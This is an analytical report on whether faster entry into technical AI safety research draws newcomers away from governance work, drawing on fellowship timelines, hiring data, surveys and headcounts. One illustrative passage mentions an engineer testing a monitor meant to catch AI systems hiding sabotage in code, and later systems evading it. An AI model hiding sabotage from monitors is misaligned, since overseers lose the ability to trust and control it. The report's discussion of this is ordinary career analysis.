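# Does faster entry into AI safety research draw people away from governance work?

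## What does the claim say, and what evidence would support it?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm, whether through misuse or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. Career advice in the field mostly divides the work into two kinds. Technical safety research is research on making AI systems safe, including alignment (getting a system to do what its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer) and evaluations (testing what a model can do). Governance work is any work on the rules, institutions and decisions that shape AI.

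Some people in the field argue that AI safety research draws in people who would do more good in governance. They say newcomers can get into research sooner than governance and learn sooner whether it is going well, so people better suited to working in a ministry or legislature end up running experiments instead.

### Two kinds of work and two contrasts

A typical technical job is research engineer at an AI company or a safety nonprofit. The engineer designs a test of whether a model behaves safely, writes the code, runs the test and studies the results. Programming is central to all such experimental work, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

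Governance work has three parts. Policy research means studying and writing about AI governance, usually at a think tank, university or nonprofit. A government post is a job or funded placement inside a legislature, ministry or agency. Advocacy means pressing officials, companies or the public for particular decisions. A typical governance job is working on the staff of a committee in the US Congress, briefing lawmakers and working on the text of bills. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a common way in is to start in the office of a lawmaker who is active on AI, then move to a committee after building experience and a network.

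Other writers divide governance work differently. 80,000 Hours listed six categories in 2023, including work inside AI companies and third-party auditing. *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) uses three: governance research, governance inside AI labs, and policy jobs. An AI company's policy team doesn't fit neatly into the three-part division because it does some policy research and some advocacy.

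Much writing about talent in AI safety runs together two contrasts, technical against governance and research against everything else. They cross:

| | Research | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | Studying how a model represents a goal | Protecting a company's model files from theft |
| **Governance** | Analysing chip export controls at a think tank | Drafting a bill; lobbying a ministry |

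Policy research is both governance work and research, so a complaint that "research" takes too many people may have nothing to do with technical work. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), for example, gives a ratio of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in US AI safety in its abstract, but its body gives the same ratio for US AI governance, where both groups do governance work. A think-tank analyst who would otherwise have been a lobbyist is a loss to advocacy but not to governance. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of posts on hiring in the field and warns that many don't define "research". The word usually seems to mean technical research but may sometimes include legal and policy research.

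Some jobs could count as either technical or governance work. The position paper *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (2024) lists policy tasks that call for technical expertise, such as setting the criteria for a "high-risk" system and checking whether developers obey the rules. Clarke (2023), in *Some talent needs in AI governance*, adds the question of whether tamper-proof monitoring of AI training is feasible. Such jobs can be classified by the question the person is working on. By that rule, an engineer who tests whether a model has a dangerous capability does technical safety research, even if a regulator reads the result, while one who studies how an inspector could verify a training run does policy research, even if the work is mostly about chips. A survey that lets people pick their own label will classify these jobs inconsistently, which matters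 when the effect may be only a few people in every hundred.

### The claim in four steps

Two lengths of time carry the argument. Entry time runs from a person's first application to the first day of paid work or a paid fellowship. A fellowship, in turn, is a paid, fixed-term programme, from about ten weeks to two years, that trains or places newcomers. Feedback time is the time between doing a piece of work and learning whether it succeeded. The claim then goes like this:

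1. Technical safety research has a shorter entry time than governance work, or a shorter feedback time.
2. Newcomers know this when they choose.
3. It changes what some of them choose.
4. Governance work ends up with fewer people, or weaker ones, than it would otherwise have had.

Diversion here means that a person does technical safety research but would have done governance work if the two had been equally quick to enter and to give feedback. This narrow definition excludes several complaints that people in the field make. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* blames status, which it says goes to researchers rather than advocates. *The Spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) uses the word "diverted" for resources that could have gone to direct political work, but attributes this to a wish not to alienate friends in a community intertwined with AI companies, and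 to insiders protecting their own standing. Both essays could be right even if nobody had been diverted in the sense used here. The remedies would also differ, because a ministry that cut its hiring time to six weeks would win people back if speed is the cause, but would only hire the same people sooner if status is.

Diversion may also be temporary. 80,000 Hours notes that people who start in technical work may be able to move to governance later, where technical training and industry experience are often an advantage. Someone who spends three years on interpretability before joining a standards agency is lost to governance during those years but quite possibly benefits it afterwards.

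A survey could settle most of the question about speed by asking people in both fields when they first applied and when they first started paid work. It would have to include people who gave up, because leaving them out would exclude the longest waits and make the slower field look faster than it is. Feedback time is harder to measure because "succeeded" can mean different things. A research engineer may learn the same day that an experiment failed, but it can take years to learn whether the whole line of research made any AI system safer. A fair comparison with a law or a policy report has to use the same standard for both fields.

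The right evidence for whether newcomers know about the difference in entry speed is the estimates they made before choosing a field. Career guides are a poor substitute because they show only what a reader could have learned. Ngo advises newcomers to begin with work that has fast feedback loops, and tells those interested in alignment that they can get started quickly. A reader who combined the two might well lean towards technical work because it is fast. But Ngo also says in the same guide that a beginner could write something that advances knowledge on a governance topic within six months, so a careful reader would conclude that policy research is quick to start as well.

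The most useful records for judging the effect on governance are those employers keep on unfilled places, the performance of recruits from one year to the next, and applicants per place (applications received divided by places offered), which measures how crowded a programme is. Hardly any of this is public. Zurek found almost no published information on the hiring needs of governance organisations. In 2023, Clarke interviewed a small number of people hiring for such organisations, who mainly described a rare combination of skills, namely judging which policies are worth having and knowing in detail how an institution would carry them out. Employers can be short of people with both skills even when they have many applicants.

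The whole claim depends on faster entry changing people's choices. This is also the hardest part to observe, because it requires knowing what the same people would have done if entering governance work took no longer than entering safety research.

### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 newcomers, of whom 700 choose technical safety research and 300 choose governance work.

Suppose that 700 of 1,000 people choose research and 300 choose governance. If 600 would have chosen research and 400 governance with equal entry and feedback times, then 100 people were diverted. But the same split could occur with no diversion, if the 700 all hold computing degrees and want to do research however long it takes to get in, and the other 300 want to do governance work however long that takes. Statisticians call this self-selection, meaning that the two groups differ because different people chose to join them.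 The split alone therefore doesn't show how many of the 700 were diverted and how many would have chosen research anyway. The number diverted could be anywhere from 0 to 700.

Collecting data on degrees would still not justify the inference. In a third version, 700 people hold computing degrees and all 700 go into research, but 100 of them would have taken a post in Congress if it had been as quick to get. A table of degrees against careers would look the same as in the version with no diversion. Degrees, like pay, can explain a split even when speed has no effect, and they can also hide an effect that speed does have.

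A change in entry speed would distinguish between the versions of the claim. Suppose one country's government cut the entry time for its posts from twelve months to three, the same as for research, and 600 of the next 1,000 newcomers there chose research and 400 chose governance. If nothing else changed, about 100 people in the earlier group had been choosing research because it was quicker to enter. Something else usually does change, so a comparison with another country helps. If the governance group in a neighbouring country, where hiring stayed slow, grew from 300 to 340 per 1,000 over the same period, then 40 of the 100 would probably have moved anyway, and 60 is the better estimate. This tests only the part of the claim about entry, because the new officials would still wait just as long to find out whether their policies worked.

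Diversion also does less damage than you would expect from the number of lost applicants. If 300 people compete for 50 governance places in a single hiring season and 100 of them leave for research, the remaining 200 still fill every place. The departures can change only who fills them.

How much that matters depends on which 100 left. Assume that employers can rank all 300 correctly:

- If the weakest 100 leave, the same 50 people get the places.
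- If the 100 are a random third, about 17 of the best 50 go with them, and employers reach down to roughly the 75th-ranked applicant to fill the gaps.
- If the strongest 100 leave, the places go to those ranked 101 to 150, and governance has lost every one of its first choices.

If governance is a crowded field, whether people leaving harms it depends on how good those people are, which a count of applicants doesn't measure.

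The example assumes that at least 50 of the remaining applicants are good enough to hire. If only 60 of the original 300 met the employers' standard and a random third left, 40 qualified applicants would remain and ten places would be empty. This could happen in practice. Zurek identified roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that prepare people for governance work and reports that at least a few of them took fewer people than they had room for, although most had plenty of applications. Advocacy depends even less on vacancies, because a determined person can found an organisation.

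### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The best evidence would come from a real hiring reform like the one in the example, where entry time changed and people's choices were observed before and after. Ideally, there would also be a comparison group that the change didn't affect. Only this kind of evidence comes close to showing what similar people do when the wait is different.

The next kind of evidence is people's stated reasons, which address the cause directly, but people don't reliably know or report their own motives. Levin (2022), in *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical*, observed that career decisions among high-achieving students are "primarily identity-driven, social, and emotional", and suspected that students rationalise them afterwards. (EAs are effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money.) If so,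 some people may say "it started sooner" because it sounds more respectable than their real reason. Others could understate the effect of timing, since few applicants like to admit that they took whichever offer came first. The most useful answers would come from people with live applications in both fields, asked at the time which they would have taken if both had started on the same day.

Shares of applications rank below that. They record what people do rather than what they say, and they are easier to get than anything ranked above them. But someone who sends three applications to research programmes and one to a governance programme counts three to one for research, even if they most wanted the governance programme. Applicants per place has the further weakness that it changes with the number of places. If a funder doubles the 50 places in the example to 100, the figure falls from six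 to three without anyone changing their mind. The real figures, which show heavy competition on both sides, share this weakness.

Opinion ranks last as evidence, even when it comes from well-placed people. Levin's post urged most effective altruists early in their careers to at least try technical research. In May 2023 Levin added a note withdrawing that conclusion and recommending governance to most of them, because governance had come to look more tractable and alignment research less so. That is a sensible reason to change the advice, but it has nothing to do with how newcomers choose. Opinions can also reflect the writer's interests. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* is by someone who runs a think tank that does the kind of work the essay wants more of, and who tells readers to discount the argument accordingly.

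## Is safety research quicker to enter than governance work, and quicker to give feedback?

Entry times are easiest to compare for fellowships, which publish their deadlines and start dates. Fellowships are also the default way for researchers to enter AI safety, as Zurek notes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

### Programme calendars

MATS is a fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks, held mainly in Berkeley and London, and most of its fellows do technical research. Applications for its summer round closed on 18 January, and the round began in June (MATS, 2026). Applications for its first autumn round closed on 7 June, and the round began on 28 September (MATS, 2026). MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the newest dates, a deadline of 6 September 2026 and a start date of 19 January 2027.

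Two of the governance programmes mainly offer policy research. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, a three-month programme in Washington, had a deadline of 1 March and a start date of 8 June. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a fellowship of similar length. Rutgers, a US university, advertised the 2026 IAPS fellowship with a deadline of 2 February and a start date of 1 June.

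The Horizon Fellowship places people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Horizon closed applications on 28 August 2025 for places starting in summer 2026 (Horizon Institute for Public Service, 2025). The next round, for summer 2027, closed on 30 August 2026, according to Horizon's announcement, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

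| Programme | Main work | Deadline | First day | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | Technical research | 18 January 2026 | June 2026 | At least 134 |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Technical research | 7 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 113 |
| MATS, winter 2027 | Technical research | 6 September 2026 | 19 January 2027 | 135 |
| GovAI, summer 2026 | Policy research | 1 March 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 99 |
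| IAPS, summer 2026 | Policy research | 2 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 119 |
| Horizon, 2026 | Government and think-tank posts | 28 August 2025 | Summer 2026 | At least 277 |
| Horizon, 2027 | Government and think-tank posts | 30 August 2026 | Summer 2027 | At least 275 |

Where a programme gives only a month or a season, the count runs to 1 June.

On these dates, policy research is as quick to enter as technical research. GovAI's wait was shorter than any of the three at MATS, and the IAPS wait was within the MATS range. One technical programme had an even shorter wait, of 85 days. Signpost News' *Applications Open for Anthropic Fellows Program 2026* gives a deadline of 26 April and a start date of 20 July, though this is a news site's report and not the company's own page.

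The gaps between these programmes are probably too small to matter much, since the wait at MATS varied by about three weeks from round to round. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* promised first responses by mid-October for a start on 22 February, which suggests that its applicants wait more than four months, longer than the year before.

MATS also has a policy and governance track, which runs on the same timetable as its technical tracks, so an applicant undecided between the two fields has no reason to choose technical research for its speed.

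Horizon is much slower, but the government isn't the main cause, because Horizon fellows who go to think tanks follow the same timetable. Selection isn't the main cause either. Horizon planned to make most of its 2027 offers by the end of November, three months after its deadline, while MATS sent its winter offers a little over two months after its own.

Most of the difference comes after the offer. Binghamton University says Horizon fellows train remotely and part-time from January to March, then have two months to look for a host organisation, and typically start in summer. Much of the wait therefore comes from how Horizon prepares and places its fellows.

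The training is designed to fit around a job, so a fellow can keep earning until the placement begins. The wait is also easier because most fellows have an offer for about the last six months of it. Horizon also runs a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives the fellowship's deadline as 22 July. This programme doesn't help newcomers, but it shows that a government placement needn't take most of a year.

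Someone who applied to MATS, IAPS and Horizon in autumn 2026 could expect final answers from all three between early November and early December. But the start dates were 19 January 2027 for MATS, 22 February for IAPS and that summer for Horizon. Asking people who received more than one offer whether the start date affected their choice would be a good test of diversion.

### What rejection adds

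The entry times in the table apply only to people who get in on their first attempt. Many technical fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and Zurek points out that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Programmes therefore turn away some good people, and each rejection lengthens the time they take to enter the field.

Someone rejected from the summer and autumn 2026 rounds of MATS but accepted in the winter round would start on 19 January 2027, a year and a day after the summer deadline. A Horizon applicant who succeeded on the first try in August 2025 would have waited less, even though Horizon is the slowest programme in the table.

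Rejection delays applicants longer when a programme recruits only once a year. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so an unsuccessful applicant can try again within months. Someone who failed to get into Horizon in 2025 and succeeded in 2026 would start in June 2027 at the earliest, about 21 months after first applying.

After a rejection from Horizon in late 2025, the same person could also have applied to another governance programme, GovAI, by 1 March and started on 8 June, around the time the successful Horizon applicants were starting. But GovAI offers three months of policy research, which is no substitute for a year inside a Senate committee for someone who wanted to work in government.

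### How long US government hiring takes

Most US government employees don't enter through a fellowship. Ordinary federal hiring currently takes a "whopping" 87 days on average, according to Starr in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*. Starr is chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy. The average has fallen from 101 days in fiscal year 2024, as reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, which also reported a new target of under 80 days.

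An applicant's own wait is shorter than the official average, because OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* counts from when a manager confirms the need to hire, before anyone has applied, to the new employee's first day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) reports an average of 101 days, with 55 from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 from then to the first day of work.

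The successful candidate must have applied during those 55 days, so on these averages they waited between 46 and 101 days. The MATS waits in the table were all longer than that.

This comparison makes government jobs look quicker to get than they are. The federal average covers all kinds of jobs, most of which have nothing to do with AI, and it leaves out people who gave up before they were hired. It also excludes Congress, which hires its own staff, so it doesn't show how long it takes to get a job with a congressional committee.

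Specialist posts may well take longer to fill. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* says critical technical roles often take six to nine months to fill, compared with weeks at private technology companies. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), on bringing AI security experts into government during a crisis, also says federal hiring typically takes months. Both documents argue for faster hiring, so their authors have a reason to stress the worst cases.

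The OPM's federal average doesn't separate out AI policy posts, so it doesn't show whether hiring for them takes about that long or closer to six to nine months. If it takes about the average time, a newcomer could start in an agency as soon as at MATS. If it takes six to nine months, direct hiring is nearly as slow as Horizon, and the claim about entry time holds for this part of governance work.

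### Which posts need a security clearance

A security clearance gives a person access to classified information, and only government jobs that involve such information require one (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*). An agency has to sponsor the applicant for a particular post, so a newcomer can't get a clearance in advance.

All federal employees go through some vetting, but "public trust" positions, where misconduct could harm government operations or public confidence, don't require a clearance.

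Posts close to the president have some of the stricter security clearance requirements. One job in the Executive Office of the President, listed on the federal jobs site USAJOBS, required at least an interim clearance before the first day. By contrast, most fellows in an FAS fellowship that places people in agencies go through a background screening but don't receive a clearance.

Many congressional jobs don't need a security clearance either. According to POGO's *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, an older guide from a watchdog group, most members of Congress had no staff member with the highest level of clearance. A newcomer can probably start working on AI bills in a lawmaker's office without a clearance, but probably not on military AI at the Pentagon.

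For posts that do need a clearance, the official waiting times look long. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), vetting across the federal government in the first three months of 2026 took 85 days for moderate-risk posts, which include those with Secret clearance, and 148 days for high-risk posts, which include those with Top Secret clearance. The targets are 40 and 75 days. Two quarters earlier, vetting for high-risk posts had taken 220 days.

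Most people don't have to wait that long to begin. An agency can make a preliminary decision, based on early checks, to let someone start work while the investigation continues. These decisions took 11 days for moderate-risk posts and 24 for high-risk ones in the second quarter of 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start before the final decision. The estimate is rough because only about half of agencies had supplied data in the previous quarter.

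The 87-day hiring average runs to the first day of work, so it already includes any vetting that delayed the start. Adding the clearance time would count that vetting twice.

Contractors report much longer waits. ClearanceJobs (2026), a recruitment site for people with clearances, gives 243 days for Top Secret and 197 for Secret among applicants from the defence industry. Part of the gap arises because the contractor figures average every case, whereas the 85 and 148 days cover only the fastest 90%.

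Older figures are even less reliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate. Much of the data agencies reported from 2020 to 2024 made the clearance process look faster than it was, so career advice that relied on those figures would have understated the wait.

The Performance Accountability Council also states that many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of the vetting. But it gives no number, and it criticizes repeated forms and fingerprinting as well as delay. It also does not report where these people went, and there is no reason to think that many went into AI safety research.

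### What people learn from an experiment, a memo and a bill

Fellows get feedback from their supervisors about equally fast in both fields. MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. GovAI fellows also meet their supervisors weekly, and IAPS offers a weekly meeting with a mentor as well as sessions where fellows discuss unfinished work. A newcomer in a fellowship can therefore get an expert's opinion on a draft research plan or policy brief within days.

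Researchers who run experiments also get feedback from their results. Suppose an engineer builds a monitor to catch AI systems that hide sabotage in computer code, and tests it overnight on 200 examples. By morning the monitor has caught 140 of them, while a crude keyword search has caught 150. The engineer now knows, without relying on a supervisor's judgment, that the monitor isn't good enough.

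Some projects follow this pattern. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a group that tests new safety techniques against simpler ones. In another group, fellows get about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences, which makes sense only if a week is enough to learn something useful. Several mentors there also answer questions within a day or two.

But some technical safety research gives slower feedback. The same page includes groups that work on mathematical theory, where a researcher may spend months on a proof before finding out that the approach fails. Those researchers may get feedback no sooner than a policy analyst does.

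Suppose an analyst writes a memo urging an agency to make AI companies report the results of their safety tests. The analyst's supervisor comments within a week, but the agency's staff never reply. They may have found the memo unconvincing or never opened it. If the agency adopts a similar rule two years later, the analyst can't be sure the memo made any difference.

A bill gives a clearer result, though a slow one. Bills lapse if they haven't passed by the end of a two-year US Congress, so the staff who worked on a bill know by then whether it became law. They learn less about the quality of their work, because a well-written bill can fail when the Senate runs out of time, and a poor one can pass as part of a larger package.

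Governments can get some feedback earlier than this. Craft and Marciano (2024), in *Low-fidelity policy design, within-design feedback, and the Universal Credit case*, discuss designing policy in short, repeated cycles, with feedback before the design is finished. (Universal Credit is a British welfare benefit.) An agency writing a reporting rule for AI companies could similarly try out a draft form on a few of them. It would soon learn whether companies could fill in the form, but not whether the rule made AI safer.

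The strongest complaint about governance work concerns that last kind of feedback. A grantmaker whom Zurek interviewed for *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* described feedback in policy work as "weak and long". In the grantmaker's view, even people who work directly in advocacy learn little about which of their actions helped. As evidence, the grantmaker pointed out that advocates often disagree strongly about what works.

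The grantmaker, whom Zurek doesn't name, had gone into grantmaking early in their own career and was explaining why people who fund AI governance often have little experience of advocacy. The view is convenient for them, but it is also plausible, since people who write a memo or a bill like those above get little clear feedback on whether it worked.

Technical research does little better by the same standard. The engineer's overnight test shows how one monitor performed on 200 examples. An improved version would reduce the risk from AI only if a company used it and acted on its warnings, and if the monitor kept working on later systems that might be better at hiding what they do, but the test provides no evidence on any of these points.

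Neel Nanda, who mentors one of the MATS research groups, looks for obstacles to making far more capable AI safe, then concentrates on those that researchers can study in today's models. This is sensible, since today's models are the only ones available. But researchers can only assume how far the results will carry over to later systems, because today's experiments can't test that.

The grantmaker's argument from disagreement applies here too. If quick experiments showed which research reduces risk, researchers should gradually converge on it. MATS alone supports work that ranges from practical tests of monitoring to mathematical theories of when people can trust an AI system. You would expect this variety if nobody knew yet which approach will matter, though it isn't proof of that, since a field may also diversify on purpose.

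Faster feedback could still affect which field people choose. Newcomers choosing a career mostly want to know whether they are good at the work. Experiments can quickly give them evidence that is hard to dispute, even when the results reveal nothing about risk. In policy research, weekly comments from a supervisor are a decent substitute. The gap is widest for someone who spends their first year trying to get a bill passed, because they could end it with no law and little idea whether anyone else would have done better.

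## What do career surveys show about the paths people choose and where they end up?

Several organisations survey people in AI safety and effective altruism about their careers. None of the published results covers how long entry or feedback takes, so they don't directly show whether speed draws newcomers into research. The surveys do give a rough idea of how many people plan each kind of work and what some former fellows went on to do.

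### What people plan to do

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, runs the EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism. The 2024 survey had 2,078 participants and included a question about their main strategy for having an impact through their career. Research was the most common answer, at 18.5%. Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, came second at 15%, and 14% were still deciding.

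The survey listed government and policy separately from research. Among people highly engaged in the movement, 22.1% chose research and 12.8% chose government and policy. Among the less engaged, the figures were 14% and 7.2%. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to fill in the survey. If so, the true shares for both paths are lower than the published ones, but the ratio between them would hardly change, because research led by a little under two to one in both groups.

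This isn't the ratio of technical safety research to AI governance. The question covered every cause that effective altruists work on, and a biologist developing vaccines and a think-tank analyst studying chip exports could both have answered "research". Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports from the same survey that the priority people give to AI risk has risen steadily, but that doesn't show how they want to work on it. Rethink Priorities runs extra analyses on request, so someone could ask for the career strategies of respondents who put AI first. That would exclude the biologist but still group the think-tank analyst with the interpretability researcher.

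Men chose research more often than women did (20.2% versus 14%). Both face the same application deadlines and start dates, so a difference in entry time doesn't readily explain the gap. Some people evidently lean towards research for other reasons, and any estimate of how many people faster entry draws away from governance work has to allow for this self-selection.

The survey also reaches fewer of the newcomers the claim is about. Undergraduates fell from 17.7% of respondents in 2020 to 9.4% in 2024, while the average age rose to 32. Many respondents chose a career years ago, when there were far fewer AI policy jobs to choose from. Rethink Charity's 2019 edition asked people which career paths they planned to follow, but those answers are too old to describe today's newcomers.

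80,000 Hours also surveyed its users about which organisations, people or books had influenced their careers or career plans. It promoted the survey through its newsletter and podcast, so the answers come largely from people who already follow its advice. They can show which sources of advice mattered to this audience, but not whether anyone followed the advice because research was quicker to enter. Since early 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused its active efforts on careers that help the world through the transition to very advanced AI, so a new round of the survey would probably reach more people choosing between AI safety research and governance. Adding a question about start dates would make that round much more useful.

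### What experienced professionals report

Some people enter AI safety in the middle of their careers. In interviews with 18 professionals who had moved into the field or were trying to, 13 described it as the most complicated career change they had ever made. The 18 had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law, government and communications.

One person went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. That is roughly twice as long as the wait for a place at MATS and nearly as long as the wait for a Horizon placement. Seven people reached a point where carrying on felt unsustainable. Several complained that employers didn't know how to assess experience from outside the field and gave little or no explanation for rejections.

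These accounts suggest that entry takes mid-career people longer than the fellowship calendars indicate. They don't show whether research or governance is slower to enter, because the interviewers didn't report separate results for people seeking jobs in each field. Many of the difficulties concerned operations, communications and management roles, which exist in both fields.

The count of 13 also shouldn't be treated as a rate, because most of the professionals volunteered after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in AI safety hiring. Someone who had switched in six weeks would have had less reason to get in touch.

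### How many people work in each field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that organisations working on AI safety have about 600 full-time-equivalent staff (two half-time employees count as one) in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The analysis estimates that staff numbers grew by 21% a year in technical work and about 30% a year in non-technical work.

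The 30% figure is much weaker evidence than it appears. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that governance is catching up quickly, which would be surprising if research were drawing many people away from it.

The author didn't have staff numbers for past years, so gave every organisation its present size from the year it began. Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, therefore appears with ten governance staff that year, and they make up the whole non-technical field. Growth from those 10 people to the 489 in the table for 2025 is almost exactly 30% a year, which may be where the figure comes from. The author also fitted a straight line to the non-technical numbers, which adds the same number of people every year, so its percentage growth keeps falling and no single rate describes it.

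The tables behind the analysis give each organisation's founding year and staff, which makes it possible to start from 2022 instead:

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the author made in 2022 | 300 | 100 |
| Staff in 2022, adding up the 2025 tables | 386 | 294 |
| Staff in 2025, adding up the same tables | 604 | 489 |
| Growth from 2022 to 2025, same tables | 56% | 66% |
| Growth per year | 16% | 18% |

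The gap between the two growth rates shrinks from nine percentage points to about two. Technical work grew by 218 people over the three years and non-technical work by 195, so the non-technical share of the total barely changed, going from 43% to 45%.

The first two rows also show that the estimates depend heavily on the method. For non-technical work in 2022, the old estimate was 100 people and the new tables imply 294. About half of the apparent rise from 100 to 489 therefore comes from adding organisations to the list and projecting today's staff back to earlier years.

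Real growth could still have been faster than the tables imply, because the method leaves out hiring by organisations that already existed. It counts 40 staff at GovAI in every year since 2018, but GovAI reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that it grew from around 30 full-time staff to 40 during 2025. The method also counts 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in every year since 2021, so it misses growth in both governance and technical safety, and the tables don't show which it undercounts more.

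The staff numbers are rough. The author checked team pages, LinkedIn and published work, then made "an intuitive guess". One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the tables have 30. The tables put 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred. That figure is also rough, and it comes from a column complaining that the number is so small, but it suggests that 90 is too low.

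The non-technical list also has gaps, including IAPS and Horizon. It has 85 people in three government bodies (the European AI Office and the British and American AI institutes) but nobody in a legislature or an ordinary ministry. Some of the people on it don't do governance work in the strict sense, such as the 20 forecasting staff at Epoch AI and 15 people at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. This count couldn't show whether research is drawing people away from congressional offices in particular.

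### What growth can and cannot rule out

Steady growth in governance counts against a large net loss of people to research. If most people who would otherwise have gone into governance had gone into research instead, and employers couldn't replace them, governance's share of the field should have fallen as the field grew, but the tables show it rising slightly.

However, growth doesn't rule out diversion. If faster entry drew 50 people into research who would otherwise have joined the non-technical staff, that staff would have reached 539 in 2025 without the diversion, growing by 83% since 2022 instead of 66%. Someone looking only at the 66% would see a healthy field and couldn't tell that it could have been larger.

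Staff numbers also depend on how many jobs there are. Non-technical work added 195 people, 50 of them at the European AI Office, in posts that exist because the European Union decided to create them. If governance loses candidates to research, employers could still fill the same posts but with weaker candidates, as in the earlier example of a crowded hiring season, and a headcount can't measure that loss.

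The two fields employ similar numbers of people, but fellowships are probably training many more for technical research than for governance. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete technical research fellowships in 2026, with a best guess in the mid-hundreds a year for governance fellowships. If the governance figure is about 500, research fellowships are training four or five people for each one trained in governance.

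One year's technical fellows would be more than three times the 604 technical staff in the 2025 tables. Some people complete two fellowships, and the tables miss some employers, but most of these fellows still seem unlikely to find research jobs unless the field grows several times over. Many will have to do something else, and if some move into governance, the surplus of trained researchers could increase the number of people working there.

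### Where former fellows work

Several organisations that run fellowships have published figures on what their alumni do next. MATS, which counts work anywhere in AI safety, reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working in the field, and more recently reported 75% for those who finished before 2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that more people are leaving the field, because it includes another year of recent fellows, some of whom may still have been looking for work.

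GovAI applies a stricter test. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate study, temporary roles or other fields, and GovAI counts the rest of AI safety as another field. The 75% for MATS, by contrast, presumably includes fellows who join a think tank to work on AI safety policy. The two percentages therefore can't show which field is better at keeping people.

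GovAI's recent alumni have gone into all three parts of governance work and into industry. GovAI lists the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks such as the Institute for Law and AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as destinations, but doesn't say how many alumni went to each.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes, including MATS, GovAI and IAPS. About 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits, and about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. These figures are only a rough guide, because Clay produced them quickly, partly with AI tools, and had no formal definition of working in AI safety. They also count people doing technical research and people doing governance work together.

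Other programmes publish less. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports that its former fellows hold influential roles across industry, academia and government, and supports this with testimonials from twelve of them. Organisations choose favourable testimonials, so these can't show where fellows usually end up.

### Who answers an alumni survey

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports on people who took part in the first four rounds of MATS, between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% said they were working on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems safe even if they aren't aligned), or doing alignment research independently. Surveys like this are biased, sometimes heavily, because people choose whether to answer.

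The 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, which implies a total of about 157. Of the 72, 56 (78%) said they were in alignment work. The share among all alumni could range from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions from it, so the true share is probably below 78%.

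A newer survey has the same weakness. MATS (2026) analysed replies from 123 alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and warns that those who opted in tend to be the more engaged and successful ones, so the results should be read as an upper bound.

The employment figures in that analysis have further problems. The written summary puts the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more in each round, but the table puts it at 83% to 100%. For one round, the table lists 94% of alumni at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap heavily. Each round has only 4 to 20 respondents. Readers cannot work out from these figures how many alumni had left technical research for governance.

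BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, avoided much of the bias that arises when people ignore questionnaires by looking people up online instead. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers all 342 people admitted to the course and estimates that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety when they got in. BlueDot later searched each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts for signs of such work, which makes it possible to see who changed direction. But BlueDot looked for AI safety work in general. To test whether people were drawn away from governance work, it would also need to know which kind of work each person had considered before the course.

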